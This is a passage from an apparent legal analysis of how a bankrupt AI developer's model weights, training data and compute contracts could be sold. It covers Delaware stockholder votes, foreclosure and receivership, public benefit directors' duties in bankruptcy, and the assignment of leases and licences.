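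The Rajans kept the assets from SeeCubic for about two and a half more years. Stream filed for Chapter 11 in March 2023, and in January 2024 the court replaced Mathu Rajan, who was running the company, with a trustee. According to *In re Stream TV Networks, Inc* (Chan, 2025), an opinion by the bankruptcy judge who approved the sale, Stream by then had no employees and nothing to sell except its technology and its stakes in other companies. Rajan's new company proposed a plan to invest in Stream in exchange for new stock. The trustee preferred a sale, according to a later opinion from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania.

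The trustee's bankers contacted about 550 potential buyers, but only SeeCubic bid. In December 2024 Judge Chan approved a free-and-clear sale to SeeCubic for a $150 million credit bid, with nearly $10 million more set aside for the costs of the case and unsecured creditors. SeeCubic could now take the assets, which the class vote had stopped it from doing in 2022. Rajan's new company and a patent licensor objected to the sale. The objections that Chan lists concern matters such as patent licences and the marketing of the assets, and none mentions the class vote.

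The objectors also argued that SeeCubic had tried to get the assets by improper means. Chan replied that a buyer's good faith depends on its conduct in the sale process, and found no evidence of fraud or collusion in that process. The objectors appealed the day after the sale order. Whatever the result of the appeal, the class vote gave the founders time and some bargaining power, but it did not stop a trustee from selling to the same buyer.

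### Foreclosure after the 2023 amendment

Delaware's legislature responded to the *Stream TV* ruling by amending section 272, which covers pledged assets. The amendment applies only to collateral, whether or not the company is insolvent. Proskauer's *Private Credit Restructuring Trends* is therefore slightly too broad when it describes the change as adding to the statute the insolvency exception that the Supreme Court did not find.

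Under the Delaware Code's *Mortgage or pledge of assets* (2025), section 271 no longer requires a stockholder vote in two situations. In the first, the lender enforces its lien under the law governing the lien and sells the collateral without the company's consent. In the second, the board agrees to a different sale, to the lender or someone else, that reduces the secured debt. Venable's *2023 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2023) gives the example of a strict foreclosure, in which the lender keeps the collateral in place of payment.

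A sale by agreement qualifies only if the collateral is worth no more than the debt the sale removes. Suppose an AI company has pledged its weights for a $4 billion loan, and the board agrees to hand them over if the lender cancels the whole debt. The deal needs no vote under section 271 if the weights are worth $3 billion, but the exemption does not apply if they are worth $6 billion. Few frontier models have been sold, so both sides could probably find experts to support their figure. A mistake about what the collateral is worth does not undo a completed sale if the buyer gave value and acted in good faith. A stockholder can still ask a court to stop the sale before closing, or seek damages from the directors afterwards.

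The amendment also narrowed the reach of charter votes like Stream's. A stockholder-consent clause that took effect on or after August 1, 2023 applies to these sales of collateral only if it expressly covers them. Older clauses keep their ordinary meaning, so Stream's clause would probably still block the same deal. OpenAI took on its present structure in October 2025, and any consent clause in the certificate it adopted then would need the express wording. Anthropic amended its charter for its public offering in November 2026. A consent clause first added then would also need that wording, but one carried over unchanged from before August 2023 might not.

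A lender can foreclose on its own with little help from the company. Under Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the state law on liens over movable and intangible property, it can seize collateral after a default without going to court, as long as it does not breach the peace. It must then give notice and sell the collateral in a commercially reasonable way. The directors cannot veto that sale, but they can pay off the debt or file for Chapter 11, which triggers an automatic stay that halts the foreclosure. If the lender proposes to keep the collateral instead of selling it, the directors can force a sale by objecting.

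### Receivers and assignees

In a receivership, a judge chooses the seller. Section 291 of Delaware's corporation law allows the Court of Chancery to appoint a receiver for an insolvent corporation at the request of any creditor or stockholder. The receiver can do whatever the corporation could have done, under the court's supervision. Because Anthropic's trust is a stockholder, it could apply for a receiver and suggest someone who understands the risks of the models. The court could reject the suggestion or refuse to appoint anyone.

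Federal judges also appoint receivers, usually at the request of a secured lender or a regulator such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. By default, a receiver's private sale requires three appraisals and a price of at least two-thirds of the appraised value. The judge can set different terms for property other than land, which would include model weights. These rules protect the price but don't address what the buyer does with the property.

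A charter vote probably would not stop a receiver's sale. Section 303 applies only in bankruptcy, so this conclusion rests on the court's authority over the property. Delaware's history offers some support for it. Valihura notes that until 1967 a statute allowed court-ordered sales without a vote of the board or the stockholders, and that the legislature probably removed it because secured creditors already had the rights they needed. The directors may be able to end the receivership by filing for Chapter 11, although courts disagree about whether a judge can take that power from them when appointing the receiver.

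In an assignment for the benefit of creditors, the board chooses the seller, called the assignee, often a firm that specializes in liquidations. In Delaware, the assignee must file an inventory with the Court of Chancery and answer to that court. In California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, assignments usually go ahead without a judge.

Charter vote requirements are most likely to be effective against an assignment for the benefit of creditors. Valihura collected older cases from at least fifteen states in which the directors of an insolvent company could sell its assets or assign them to creditors without a stockholder vote, but none came from Delaware. Whether an assignment counts as a "sale, lease or exchange" under section 271 is still open, though a federal judge in Massachusetts held in 1923 that an assignment was not a sale. A charter that requires a vote on any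 "other disposition" avoids that question. One dictionary definition the Delaware court relied on describes an assignment as a transfer of property "to be used for the benefit of creditors". It is also unclear whether the 2023 amendment would remove such a requirement, because it covers only sales, leases and exchanges of collateral.

### Suing to stop a sale

Section 124 of Delaware's corporation law protects completed sales, but it allows a stockholder or the attorney general to sue before the sale is completed. In a stockholder's suit, the court can set aside a signed contract with the buyer only if everyone who signed it is a party to the suit and the result would be fair. The court can also order compensation for the buyer's losses, but not for its expected profits.

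The stockholder would have to persuade a judge that selling to a particular buyer exceeded the corporation's powers, which is difficult when Delaware law lets every corporation sell all its property. A missed class vote is much easier to prove. In *Stream TV*, the court only had to decide what "other disposition" meant.

A bankruptcy filing by the company would halt a stockholder's suit, because the automatic stay covers suits against the company and attempts to control estate property. The stockholder could ask the bankruptcy judge to lift the stay or could object to the sale in that court. Claims that the directors harmed the company would belong to the estate, so a trustee could settle them. An attorney general might rely on the stay's exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers. The company would probably answer that a suit to freeze its most valuable asset was an attempt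 to control estate property.

If a company files for bankruptcy only to escape a lawsuit, the court may dismiss the case. Stream did this in 2021, while SeeCubic was asking the Court of Chancery for a final judgment. The bankruptcy court dismissed the case as a bad-faith attempt to gain a tactical advantage.

### What a trust that elects directors can still do

A trust whose only real power is to elect directors has a say in the sale for as long as those directors control the sale. The table shows how this differs by route for a Delaware company. "Charter vote" means a class vote on any disposition of the company's main assets. Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's foundation is known to have such a vote.

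| Route | Who controls the sale | Court approval | Would a charter vote block it? | What the trust keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter 11 sale by management | Directors | Required | Probably not | Influence through directors; right to object |
| Chapter 11 or Chapter 7 sale by a trustee | Trustee | Usually required | Probably not | At most a right to object |
| Chapter 11 plan | Directors at first; creditors may propose plans later | Required | No, the judge can override it | Influence over the first plan; right to object |
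| Foreclosure by the lender | Lender | Not required | Doubtful, even with express wording | Directors can repay the debt or file for Chapter 11 |
| Agreed sale of collateral | Directors and lender | Not required | Yes, if the clause is old enough or expressly covers it | Influence through directors |
| Receivership | Receiver | Required | Probably not | Right to seek a receiver in Delaware; right to ask the court to be heard |
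| Assignment for creditors | Assignee chosen by directors | Depends on the state | Probably | Influence over whether to assign and to whom |

The trust loses most of its influence when a bankruptcy trustee, receiver or lender takes over. It could still elect directors, but they would no longer control the models. In Chapter 11, it might try to replace directors who favored a buyer it distrusted. The judge could block the change if it threatened the reorganization, and creditors could use the dispute as a reason to ask for a bankruptcy trustee. The directors' duties in running the sale might also prevent them from doing what the trust wanted.

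The trust's best opportunity comes earlier, when the company borrows. A lender can foreclose on the weights only if the company has pledged them. Under section 272, the board can pledge assets without the stockholders' consent unless the charter requires it. A charter could therefore give the trust a vote on any lien over the weights. Without that vote, the trust would have to rely on its directors to refuse the lien, possibly when the company badly needed the loan.

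## Whether the seller must take the highest price or weigh the public benefit

Suppose the directors of an insolvent AI company still control its sale and have bids of $7 billion from a buyer that promises nothing and $6 billion from a buyer that agrees to keep the old safety limits. Under Delaware law, a PBC's directors must balance money against the public benefit, but bankruptcy courts generally expect whoever runs the estate to get as much as possible for creditors. No court appears to have decided which duty prevails when a PBC sells its business in bankruptcy. The closest ruling came in July 2026, when a Delaware judge considered for the first time what a PBC's directors owe its stockholders when they hand over control of the company.

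### The duty to maximize the value of the estate

The Bankruptcy Code sets no goal for a section 363 sale, so courts have supplied one. According to Silberglied's *Can a Lower Bid for a Debtor's Assets Be Approved as "Better"* (2021), courts agree almost universally that the seller must try to maximize value for the estate and its creditors.

The best-known authority is *CFTC v. Weintraub* (1985), in which the Supreme Court described a trustee's duty to "maximize the value of the estate". The dispute was over whether the trustee of a failed commodities broker could waive the company's attorney-client privilege, not over competing bids. The Court also wrote that directors who stay in charge during bankruptcy owe creditors and stockholders essentially the same duties as a trustee would. A creditor who wanted the $7 billion bid could combine the two statements to argue that the directors must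 accept it, whatever purpose the charter sets.

### The argument for balancing in Chapter 11

Christopher Hampson, a law professor at the University of Florida, disputes that conclusion in two articles. *Bankruptcy & The Benefit Corporation* (2022) argues that a company's commitment to a public benefit should survive insolvency. *Bankruptcy Fiduciaries* (2025) works out the legal basis in more detail.

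The argument starts from the difference between the chapters of the Bankruptcy Code. A trustee must obey the document that created the trust, and for a bankruptcy estate that document is the Code. In Chapter 7, the Code directs the trustee to "collect and reduce to money the property of the estate". The Court cited that provision in *Weintraub*, a Chapter 7 case. The provision does not apply in Chapter 11, where the aim is to reach a plan. Hampson infers that a Chapter 11 trustee's main duty is to preserve the business while the parties negotiate a plan.

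The Code does not list fiduciary duties, so they must come at least partly from another source. Hampson argues that they should follow the principle of *Butner v. United States* (1979), in which the Supreme Court held that state law generally defines property rights in bankruptcy unless a federal interest requires a different result.

A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 959(b), provides more direct support. It requires a trustee or debtor in possession to manage and operate property "according to the requirements of the valid laws of the State" where it is located. If section 959(b) covers Delaware's balancing rule, the directors of a bankrupt PBC must keep following that rule, and so must a trustee who replaces them. Hampson adds that a company could otherwise file for bankruptcy to get rid of its public benefit obligations.

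Section 959(b) provides weak support for this argument, as Hampson partly acknowledges. Congress originally wanted to ensure that trustees paid state taxes. Courts later applied the provision to state regulation more generally, and a handful have applied it to fiduciary duties. But courts have also held that the neighboring subsection, which lets people sue a trustee over how the trustee runs a business, does not cover claims for breach of fiduciary duty. The whole section can reasonably be read to cover only a trustee's obligations to outsiders, such as complying with pollution rules, and not duties to the estate.

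The wording of section 959(b) causes other problems. Copies of model weights could be on servers in several states, none of them Delaware. Hampson answers that, under ordinary choice-of-law rules, the law of the state of incorporation or of the court that appointed the trustee would apply. A creditor could also argue that selling an entire company is different from managing or operating it. Partly for that reason, courts already disagree about whether the section applies to Chapter 7 liquidations.

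*Butner* helps only if federal law leaves a gap. Stephen Lubben, another bankruptcy scholar whom Hampson quotes, maintains that a debtor in possession takes on new duties under federal law, and he questions whether state law should interfere with something so essential to Chapter 11. If *Weintraub* states a federal duty that applies in every chapter, there is no gap for Delaware law to fill. The outcome depends largely on whether a judge reads *Weintraub* as a general rule or as a description of liquidation. Most judges have treated it as fairly general, so a PBC's board would probably start at a disadvantage.

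### What balancing could not change

Even if a court accepted the argument, it would affect only part of the sale. Hampson concedes that a fiduciary duty cannot alter the protections for secured creditors, the constraints on section 363 sales or the rules for confirming a plan. *When Benefit Corporations File For Bankruptcy, Will Anything Be Different?*, Hampson's short summary of the 2022 article, describes the rules on adequate protection and absolute priority as "guardrails" that state fiduciary duties cannot override. A lender with a lien on the weights could still bid its debt at the auction, and the proceeds would still go to creditors in the usual order. Hampson also accepts that a Chapter 7 trustee should maximize value.

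The seller still has some discretion over the choice of buyer and the design of the auction. Hampson proposes that a PBC draft bidding procedures that show how the sale meets the balancing duty. Under this proposal, the judge would also ask whether the procedures have broad support from the estate's beneficiaries and whether the company could make the same sale through a plan, on which creditors vote. This last condition conflicts with current practice, in which section 363 sales have become a common way to exit Chapter 11. An AI developer would find it particularly hard to meet if its researchers were leaving while the creditors negotiated.

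Hampson also proposes a "benefit committee" to represent creditors that are themselves nonprofits or benefit corporations. It could hire lawyers, demand documents and negotiate over the sale. In a Chapter 11 case, the Justice Department's U.S. Trustee normally appoints a committee of unsecured creditors, and the estate pays the committee's expenses. The court can order additional committees if some creditors or stockholders would otherwise lack adequate representation.

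In an AI company's bankruptcy, a university or safety nonprofit that the company owes money might ask for a seat on the creditors' committee, but members of the public could not, because they are not creditors. Hampson warns that creditors who care about the mission may also have sold their claims to distressed-debt investors before the case begins. Anthropic's trust could request a stockholders' committee instead, but most courts refuse such requests unless stockholders are substantially likely to receive a meaningful payment, and the trust's Class T stock could never bring one.

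Other scholars doubt that bankruptcy can accommodate a social mission at all. In a 2017 book that Hampson cites, Dana Brakman Reiser and Steven Dean call bankruptcy "an especially fraught type of exit for social enterprises" and recommend alternatives outside court. The same year, Jonathan Brown proposed several pieces of legislation to ensure that social enterprises keep their distinctive values in bankruptcy, which suggests that existing law may not be enough.

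Such legislation could be blunt. Under a bill introduced in Congress in 2020, as Silberglied describes it, a judge choosing between bids would have had to approve the one that best preserved jobs, employment terms and retirees' benefits. The bill set no limit on how much less that bid could be worth. It did not become law, and it would not have covered a benefit such as the safe development of AI.

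### The MPower ruling

The argument for balancing in Chapter 11 is useful to a PBC's board only if Delaware law lets the board turn down the higher bid. The Delaware Court of Chancery's opinion in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P* (Cook, 2026) indicates that it does.

MPower Financing is a PBC that lends to international students. Its loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025, and an attempt to raise up to $100 million by selling stock had failed. On January 20, two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, offered $15 million. They already held nearly $109 million of MPower's debt and 25.5% of its common stock, and Tilden Park had chosen two of MPower's directors. The day before the deadline, the funds raised the offer to $20 million and added an option to convert the existing debt into stock at $2.04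 a share. MPower's last financing round, in 2021, had valued the stock at $15.50 a share.

The board approved these terms on a non-exclusive basis, with the two Tilden Park directors abstaining, and asked a committee of three independent directors to consider the deal. The committee's financial adviser looked for alternatives that would dilute the other stockholders less. Outside investors had nine days to submit terms. The adviser also turned away a group of existing stockholders who offered $20 million. Stockholders with more than half the shares wrote to the board to object and ask for a vote, but MPower never held one.

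The committee approved the deal on March 28. Under the final terms, the funds lent $28.1 million and could convert the loan to shares at $2.25 each, which would give them about 85% of the stock. They could also appoint seven directors, a majority of the board. MPower needed the consent of both funds to issue stock, change its corporate documents or file for bankruptcy.

Stockholders with nearly 30% of the shares sued. They relied on *Revlon* (1986), the Delaware decision under which directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best price reasonably available. Cook concluded that this duty does not bind a PBC's directors, because focusing only on price is inconsistent with a statute that requires them to balance other interests. A change of control might still justify closer review than an ordinary business decision receives. Cook left open whether to apply what the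 opinion calls "PBC" enhanced scrutiny, under which a court would ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness.

The case ended on a narrower ground, the safe harbor in section 365(b) of Delaware's corporation law for PBC directors' informed and disinterested decisions. The stockholders conceded that the committee was disinterested and complained only that it had not searched hard enough for a better price, which concerns one of the three interests that directors must balance. They later argued that the committee had done no balancing, but they had not put this in their complaint or used their right to request the company's records. MPower also received cash that it urgently needed, so the deal was not a giveaway.

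Cook therefore dismissed the claims against the directors. The claim that the funds had helped them breach their duties also failed, because directors protected by section 365(b) count as having fulfilled their duties, which leaves no breach to assist. Some other Delaware protections only shield directors from paying damages, and an outsider can still be liable for assisting the breach. Section 365(b) thus also gives some protection to a buyer that negotiates with a PBC's independent directors.

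The court's *Revlon* conclusion is less secure than its dismissal of the case. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out that the court did not rely on that conclusion to dismiss the case and that it does not bind future courts. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) treats the conclusion as a holding and describes the safe harbor as a statutory business judgment rule. The difference may matter little to directors with a clean process, since the safe harbor protected MPower's committee independently of the *Revlon* discussion.

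The same protection covers directors who do nothing identifiable for the public benefit. MPower's directors gave control to lenders, and nobody sued to defend the mission. According to Morrison Foerster, the complaint used the words "public benefit" only once, to describe what kind of company MPower was. The plaintiffs included Educational Testing Service, the nonprofit that runs the TOEFL English test, but they did not claim that students would be worse off, and the students had no right to sue. The law firm Cooley observes that the directors won because the plaintiffs never alleged a failure to balance, not because the record showed any balancing.

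If the funds convert their debt, they will have enough votes to drop MPower's public benefit. In 2020, Delaware removed the supermajority vote required to leave PBC status, as Cooley notes. An AI developer that ran short of cash could lose its public benefit purpose in the same way, without a bankruptcy or a sale of its models. Anthropic and OpenAI have special classes of stock that would make this harder, though a desperate board might ask the holders to give up some of their rights to secure a rescue for the company.

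### What counts as the "highest and best" offer

A board that preferred the $6 billion bid in bankruptcy would need to persuade the judge that this bid was the better offer. Bidding procedures usually call for the "highest and best" offer, a phrase that isn't in the Bankruptcy Code. The phrase comes from older disputes about sales by trustees and executors, according to Hampson, and bankruptcy courts widely adopted it in the 1980s. Judges generally defer to the seller's choice if it rests on a reasonable business judgment.

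When courts have approved lower bids, they have usually done so for financial reasons. Silberglied gives the example of a buyer that offers less cash but takes over some of the seller's debts. A lower bid may also close sooner, which saves money for a company that loses cash every day, or it may be more likely to close. If the $7 billion buyer had only an 80% chance of completing the purchase, its bid would have an expected value of $5.6 billion, leaving aside whatever the company could get after a failed deal. The $6 billion bid would then be better on financial grounds alone.

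A judge approving a sale can add other considerations to the financial ones, as in *In re Bakalis* (1998). A trustee was selling shares in a small bank in Queens, New York. A competing bank bid $11.2 million but kept broad rights to walk away, and the trustee chose an investor group that offered $10.5 million without material conditions. The judge approved the choice mainly because the competing bank might withdraw but, as Hampson recounts, also observed that the investors would keep the bank running as a neighborhood institution.

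An AI company's board could make a similar case against a large rival whose purchase might face a long antitrust review. It could add that researchers who distrusted the buyer might quit before closing, leaving the estate with a less valuable business if the deal collapsed. These arguments don't depend on the company being a PBC, and they would also favor a careless buyer with its money ready.

Purely non-financial reasons for accepting a lower bid have much less support. In *In re After Six, Inc.* (1993), a bankrupt maker of formal wear chose the higher of two bids, although the lower bidder had agreed to employ its former workers. The union and the creditors' committee preferred the lower bid, and the higher one would have paid the creditors it represented only slightly more. The judge was "somewhat appalled" that the company had not considered the jobs, but approved its choice because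 it was within the company's discretion. He added that he would have approved the lower bid if the company had chosen it. The ruling did not depend on this remark, and Silberglied found no court that relied on it in the following 27 years to approve a lower bid that saved jobs.

The question came up again in 2020, in the bankruptcy of BJ Services. The company wanted to sell equipment for $1 million to a buyer that might keep up to ten workers. A secured lender had bid $1.1 million of the debt it was owed. The parties settled before the judge ruled.

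In 2009, an Arizona bankruptcy judge rejected a much higher bid for a professional hockey team because it did not protect the National Hockey League's right to decide where its teams play. This is a rare example of a court putting a non-financial interest ahead of a higher price. But the league had its own right to enforce against the team, while a purpose clause gives the public no right against an AI company.

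Silberglied doubts that judges should defer to an ordinary company's directors when they accept a lower bid to save jobs, because this is a policy choice in which directors have no special expertise. The company could still propose the lower bid, but it would have to convince the judge. He suggests an exception for PBCs. A PBC has announced, long before any bankruptcy, that its aims go beyond wealth, so its creditors should not be surprised when its directors act accordingly. He also reads section 959(b) as requiring the directors to keep balancing those aims against wealth during bankruptcy.

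The point about surprise is persuasive for lenders who negotiated their own terms, since they could have charged more interest or taken a lien. It is weaker for an employee owed wages or a person with a claim for damages. It also doesn't settle how large a discount is acceptable. In the example, choosing the safer buyer costs creditors $1 billion, or about 14% of the higher bid. In BJ Services the gap was about 9%, and the court never ruled on even that smaller gap.

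### Public benefit corporations that have gone bankrupt

Bankruptcies of PBCs have so far done little to settle this question. When the 2022 article came out, Hampson had found one bankruptcy filing by a benefit corporation, Medolac Laboratories in Nevada, and it did not raise these issues. AppHarvest, a Kentucky greenhouse company and Delaware PBC, filed for Chapter 11 in July 2023, and new owners took over its farms. Its stated benefits included helping people in Appalachia, but no published opinion in the case appears to address whether that goal could justify accepting a lower bid.

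An older case better shows what can happen to a mission in a sale, although the company was not a benefit corporation. Big Idea Productions made *VeggieTales*, a Christian cartoon series, and its founder had refused any deal that would remove the religious content. By 2002 the company was in serious financial trouble, and several Christian companies bid for its assets when it went bankrupt. Hampson reports that the two leading bids were almost double what Big Idea owed its main lender, LaSalle Bank, but the bank wanted assurance that the winner could pay. The assets went to a secular company, Classic Media, which DreamWorks later bought. In 2014 DreamWorks released a new version on Netflix without the original religious content.

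Benefit corporation status might have given Big Idea's directors a stronger reason to favor a Christian buyer. It would not have resolved a lender's doubts about whether the buyer had the money.

### What a PBC's board may do and must do

Outside bankruptcy, a Delaware PBC's directors must inform themselves about the stockholders' financial interests, the effects on other people and the stated public benefit. According to the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026), they "can and must balance" these interests. Directors with a personal stake in the deal lose the legal safe harbor for these decisions, so they should leave the decision to others. After weighing the interests, the board may sell to the highest bidder or to a lower bidder that would respect the company's purpose, and a stockholder would have difficulty challenging either decision.

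In Chapter 11, the board must also respect liens and the order of payment, and get the judge's approval. It is probably allowed to recommend a somewhat lower bid with safety commitments, but no ruling guarantees that the judge will accept one. Support from creditors would help a great deal, as would announcing early that safety commitments count in comparing bids. In a 2020 Wyoming case that Hampson cites, a bidder complained that the seller had given it no credit for its plan to keep a plant open. The judge was unsympathetic because the bidder had not raised the point during the bidding.

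OpenAI's directors could face a sharper conflict if selling the model weights counts as a safety and security matter, because on those matters its certificate lets them consider only the mission. Under *Weintraub*, they would have to get the most for creditors. Section 959(b) might not resolve this conflict even if it covers the ordinary balancing duty, because it refers to state laws and a certificate is a private document. A judge would have to decide whether Delaware's general rule that directors must follow the certificate is enough to bring the certificate's terms under section 959(b).

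Under the ordinary PBC rule, the directors do not have to choose the safer buyer. They meet their duty if they properly consider the alternative before taking the $7 billion, even if the new owner then drops every safety limit.

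## How model weights, data and compute contracts pass to a buyer

To run an AI business, a buyer needs chips as well as model weights, and it may need data and software that the bankrupt company used under licence. The estate can sell what the company owned with only the court's approval, but it may need a supplier's consent to transfer a contract. That supplier can set conditions for its consent, which could in principle include safety limits that would not otherwise bind the buyer after the sale.

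### Model weights

A company that trained its own model owns the weights, so the estate can sell them without an outsider's consent. The buyer's legal protection is less certain. Copyright covers human expression, and a training run sets the weights automatically, so a copyright claim is doubtful. The main protection is trade secret law, which applies only if the owner took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret. Baker Donelson warns that a distressed company may struggle to prove this if it has cut its security staff and spending.

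Trade secret law is also an imperfect remedy for the theft of model weights, which are easy to copy. The buyer could sue a former employee who took the weights, but if the employee posted them online, the buyer would probably lose trade secret protection for good. A rival that trained a similar model independently would owe the buyer nothing. If the company had already published the weights, as developers of open-weight models do, the buyer would be paying mainly for the brand, the staff and any unreleased versions.

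The sale process can expose the model and the company's trade secrets. Bidders want to examine the model before they buy it, so a careful seller lets them test it on the seller's servers without downloading it. The Bankruptcy Code requires the judge to protect trade secrets in court filings if the owner asks. After closing, the buyer will want the seller, its contractors and its cloud hosts to delete their copies. Deletion matters for safety as well as for the price, because the old charter would not bind anyone who kept a copy.

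A lender's lien on the weights affects who controls the sale and who gets the proceeds. Under Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a lender usually protects a lien on intangible property by filing a public notice that describes the collateral. Baker Donelson cautions that standard descriptions may not fit weights and data well. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, cites newer rules that let a lender protect a lien on some electronic records by taking control of them. Those rules suit cryptocurrency better than weights, because a lender cannot easily show exclusive control of a file that others can copy.

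If the lender made a mistake, the estate can usually cancel the lien. In the earlier example of a $6 billion sale, a $4 billion secured loan and $8.5 billion of unsecured claims, the lender would then share the proceeds with the other creditors, and each would recover about 46 cents on the dollar. The lender would get about $1.8 billion instead of $4 billion, and it could no longer bid its debt at the auction. Uncertainty about liens can also make it harder to borrow money for the bankruptcy case, which puts pressure on the company to sell quickly.

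### Training data

A trained model runs without its training data, so the buyer needs the data mainly to train later models. Data that the company created or collected itself passes with the company's other assets, subject to special limits on selling personal information. Much of the rest is licensed from publishers and other suppliers. According to Baker Donelson, these licences frequently restrict use to the original licensee and prohibit transfer, so the buyer will often have to negotiate its own.

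A data licence could also restrict the sale of the model. Chafetz and colleagues note that some licences restrict the commercial use of materials developed from the data, and that courts have not yet directly addressed how these restrictions apply to AI training. A publisher could argue that the weights are such a material, so the estate cannot sell them without permission. The estate would probably answer that the restriction covers copies and adaptations of the publisher's work, not numbers that a computer derived from millions of works. If the publisher won, a free-and-clear order might not help the buyer much, because it cannot improve the estate's title.

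### Keeping and transferring a compute contract

A leading AI developer's largest contracts are for computing power. Anthropic's filing of November 10 listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due within 12 months of September 30, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). At least $276.2 billion is for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the suppliers deliver it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Its customers, by contrast, can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A buyer would probably want some of these contracts and not others.

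Under section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code, the estate can reject an executory contract or "assume" it, which means performing it in full. Either choice needs the court's approval, which judges usually give. Once the estate has assumed a contract, it can assign it to the buyer.

Suppose a company has missed $400 million in payments to a cloud provider, and the buyer wants the contract. The estate must cure the default by paying the arrears, or give adequate assurance that it will pay them promptly. It must also compensate the provider for any financial loss the default caused. The provider is also entitled to "adequate assurance of future performance", which in practice means evidence that the buyer can pay the bills and comply with the other terms. After the assignment, the estate is not liable for the buyer's breaches.

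Section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code overrides most clauses that would let a compute provider block assignment of its contract or end it because of the bankruptcy. But the buyer has to take the contract as a whole, including any rules on acceptable use, which cloud contracts often contain. Those rules will bind the buyer even though the seller's charter does not. Only the provider could enforce them, and it could agree to drop them.

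Under the Code, rejecting a contract counts as a breach just before the bankruptcy filing, so the supplier's claim for damages is normally unsecured. In the example above, with the lender's lien intact, if rejecting a chip contract caused the supplier a $5 billion loss, the unsecured creditors' recovery would fall from 20 cents on the dollar to less than 13. Creditors therefore have a reason to prefer a bidder that takes over the large compute contracts, whatever its attitude to safety.

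In Chapter 11, the estate can usually put off deciding whether to keep a contract until the court confirms a plan, but a supplier can ask the judge to set an earlier date. In Chapter 7, the estate loses any contract that the trustee has not assumed within 60 days, unless the judge extends the period. A Chapter 11 company that rents chips must generally start paying the rent on time 60 days into the case. If it rents the data center building, it has 120 days to decide whether to keep the lease. The judge can extend this by 90 days, and any further extension needs the landlord's consent.

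### Leases of chips and disguised loans

These rules apply to a chip lease only if it is a true lease. Under state law, that depends on the economics of the deal, not on what the parties called it. A lease that the customer cannot cancel is treated as a loan secured by the chips if it runs for their whole useful life or lets the customer buy them at the end for a nominal price. AI chips lose value quickly, so a long lease could well outlast their useful life.

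The difference between a true lease and a loan can be worth billions of dollars. Suppose a company still owes $10 billion under a chip lease, and the chips are now worth $4 billion. If the contract is a true lease, a buyer that wants the chips must take it over and pay the full rent, unless the supplier agrees to a discount. If the contract is a loan, the estate owns the chips and may be able to sell them for $4 billion. The supplier would receive that money through its lien and have an unsecured claim for the other $6 billion. If the supplier had treated the deal as a lease and never filed notice of a lien, its entire $10 billion claim could be unsecured.

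*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses these notes to pay its chip rent and that the interest compounds instead of falling due in cash. This arrangement does not by itself turn the lease into a loan, but a buyer would need to consider the lease and the credit separately, because section 365(c)(2) bars the estate from assuming a contract to lend the company money. If Anthropic filed for bankruptcy with part of the Broadcom financing undrawn, the buyer could take over the lease but probably could not draw the remaining credit meant to pay the rent.

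A supplier might argue that delivering more chips on deferred payment terms is a form of credit, which would let it stop deliveries. The legislative history in GovInfo's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* offers some support. A House report on section 365(c) stated that a trustee should not be able to demand "additional transfers of property under lease commitments". But the final compromise dropped a Senate provision on contracts to deliver equipment, and the accompanying statement limits the rule to cash and lines of credit, excluding ordinary leases and contracts for services paid for over time. The supplier would probably lose if the deal was a true lease.

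### Licences that need the licensor's consent

Patent and copyright licensors have more power than cloud providers to block the transfer of a contract to a buyer. Section 365(c)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code prevents the estate from assuming or assigning a contract without the other party's consent if the law outside bankruptcy excuses that party from dealing with anyone but the debtor. Courts have applied this rule to nonexclusive patent licences and generally treat nonexclusive copyright licences the same way. An ordinary cloud contract probably falls outside the rule because one paying customer is much like another, although the rule might cover software licences bundled with the service.

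The estate needs the licensor's consent to transfer a licence of this kind to a buyer, wherever in the country the bankruptcy case is heard. ABI's *Ninth Circuit Slams Shut the Back Door Access to Patented Technology* describes a company that had paid once for a worldwide patent licence and tried to transfer it in bankruptcy. The Ninth Circuit upheld the patent holder's objection even though the company had already paid in full.

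Courts disagree about whether a bankrupt company can keep a licence for itself over the licensor's objection. In *Perlman v. Catapult Entertainment, Inc* (Fletcher, 1999), a company building an online gaming network used patents licensed from Stephen Perlman. Its bankruptcy plan would have made it a subsidiary of another firm and distributed about $14 million to its creditors and owners. The company asked to assume some 140 contracts, including the patent licences, and Perlman objected to those. The lower courts allowed it to keep the licences, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. It applied the hypothetical test, under which a company cannot keep a licence over the licensor's objection if the law would bar its transfer to a hypothetical third party, even if the company plans no transfer.

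Fletcher relied on the wording of the section, under which a trustee may not "assume or assign" such a contract. The company's reading would have changed "or" to "and". The company argued that its reading was better bankruptcy policy, and Fletcher replied that policy was for Congress to decide.

The First Circuit had applied the competing "actual" test two years earlier in *Institut Pasteur v. Cambridge Biotech* (Cyr, 1997). Cambridge Biotech made HIV tests using Pasteur's patents and planned to sell all its stock to a subsidiary of bioMérieux, a direct competitor of Pasteur. Pasteur argued that this amounted to giving its competitor the licences. The court disagreed because the same corporation would go on using the patents under a new owner. Pasteur could have negotiated a clause ending the licences on a change of control but had not.

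Morgan Lewis lists the Third, Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits as following the hypothetical test and the First and Fifth as following the actual test. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably file in Delaware or California, where the Third and Ninth Circuits apply the stricter hypothetical test. The New York bankruptcy court takes a third approach, which lets existing management keep a licence but not a trustee. A company there could lose a licence it depended on if the judge replaced its managers with a trustee.

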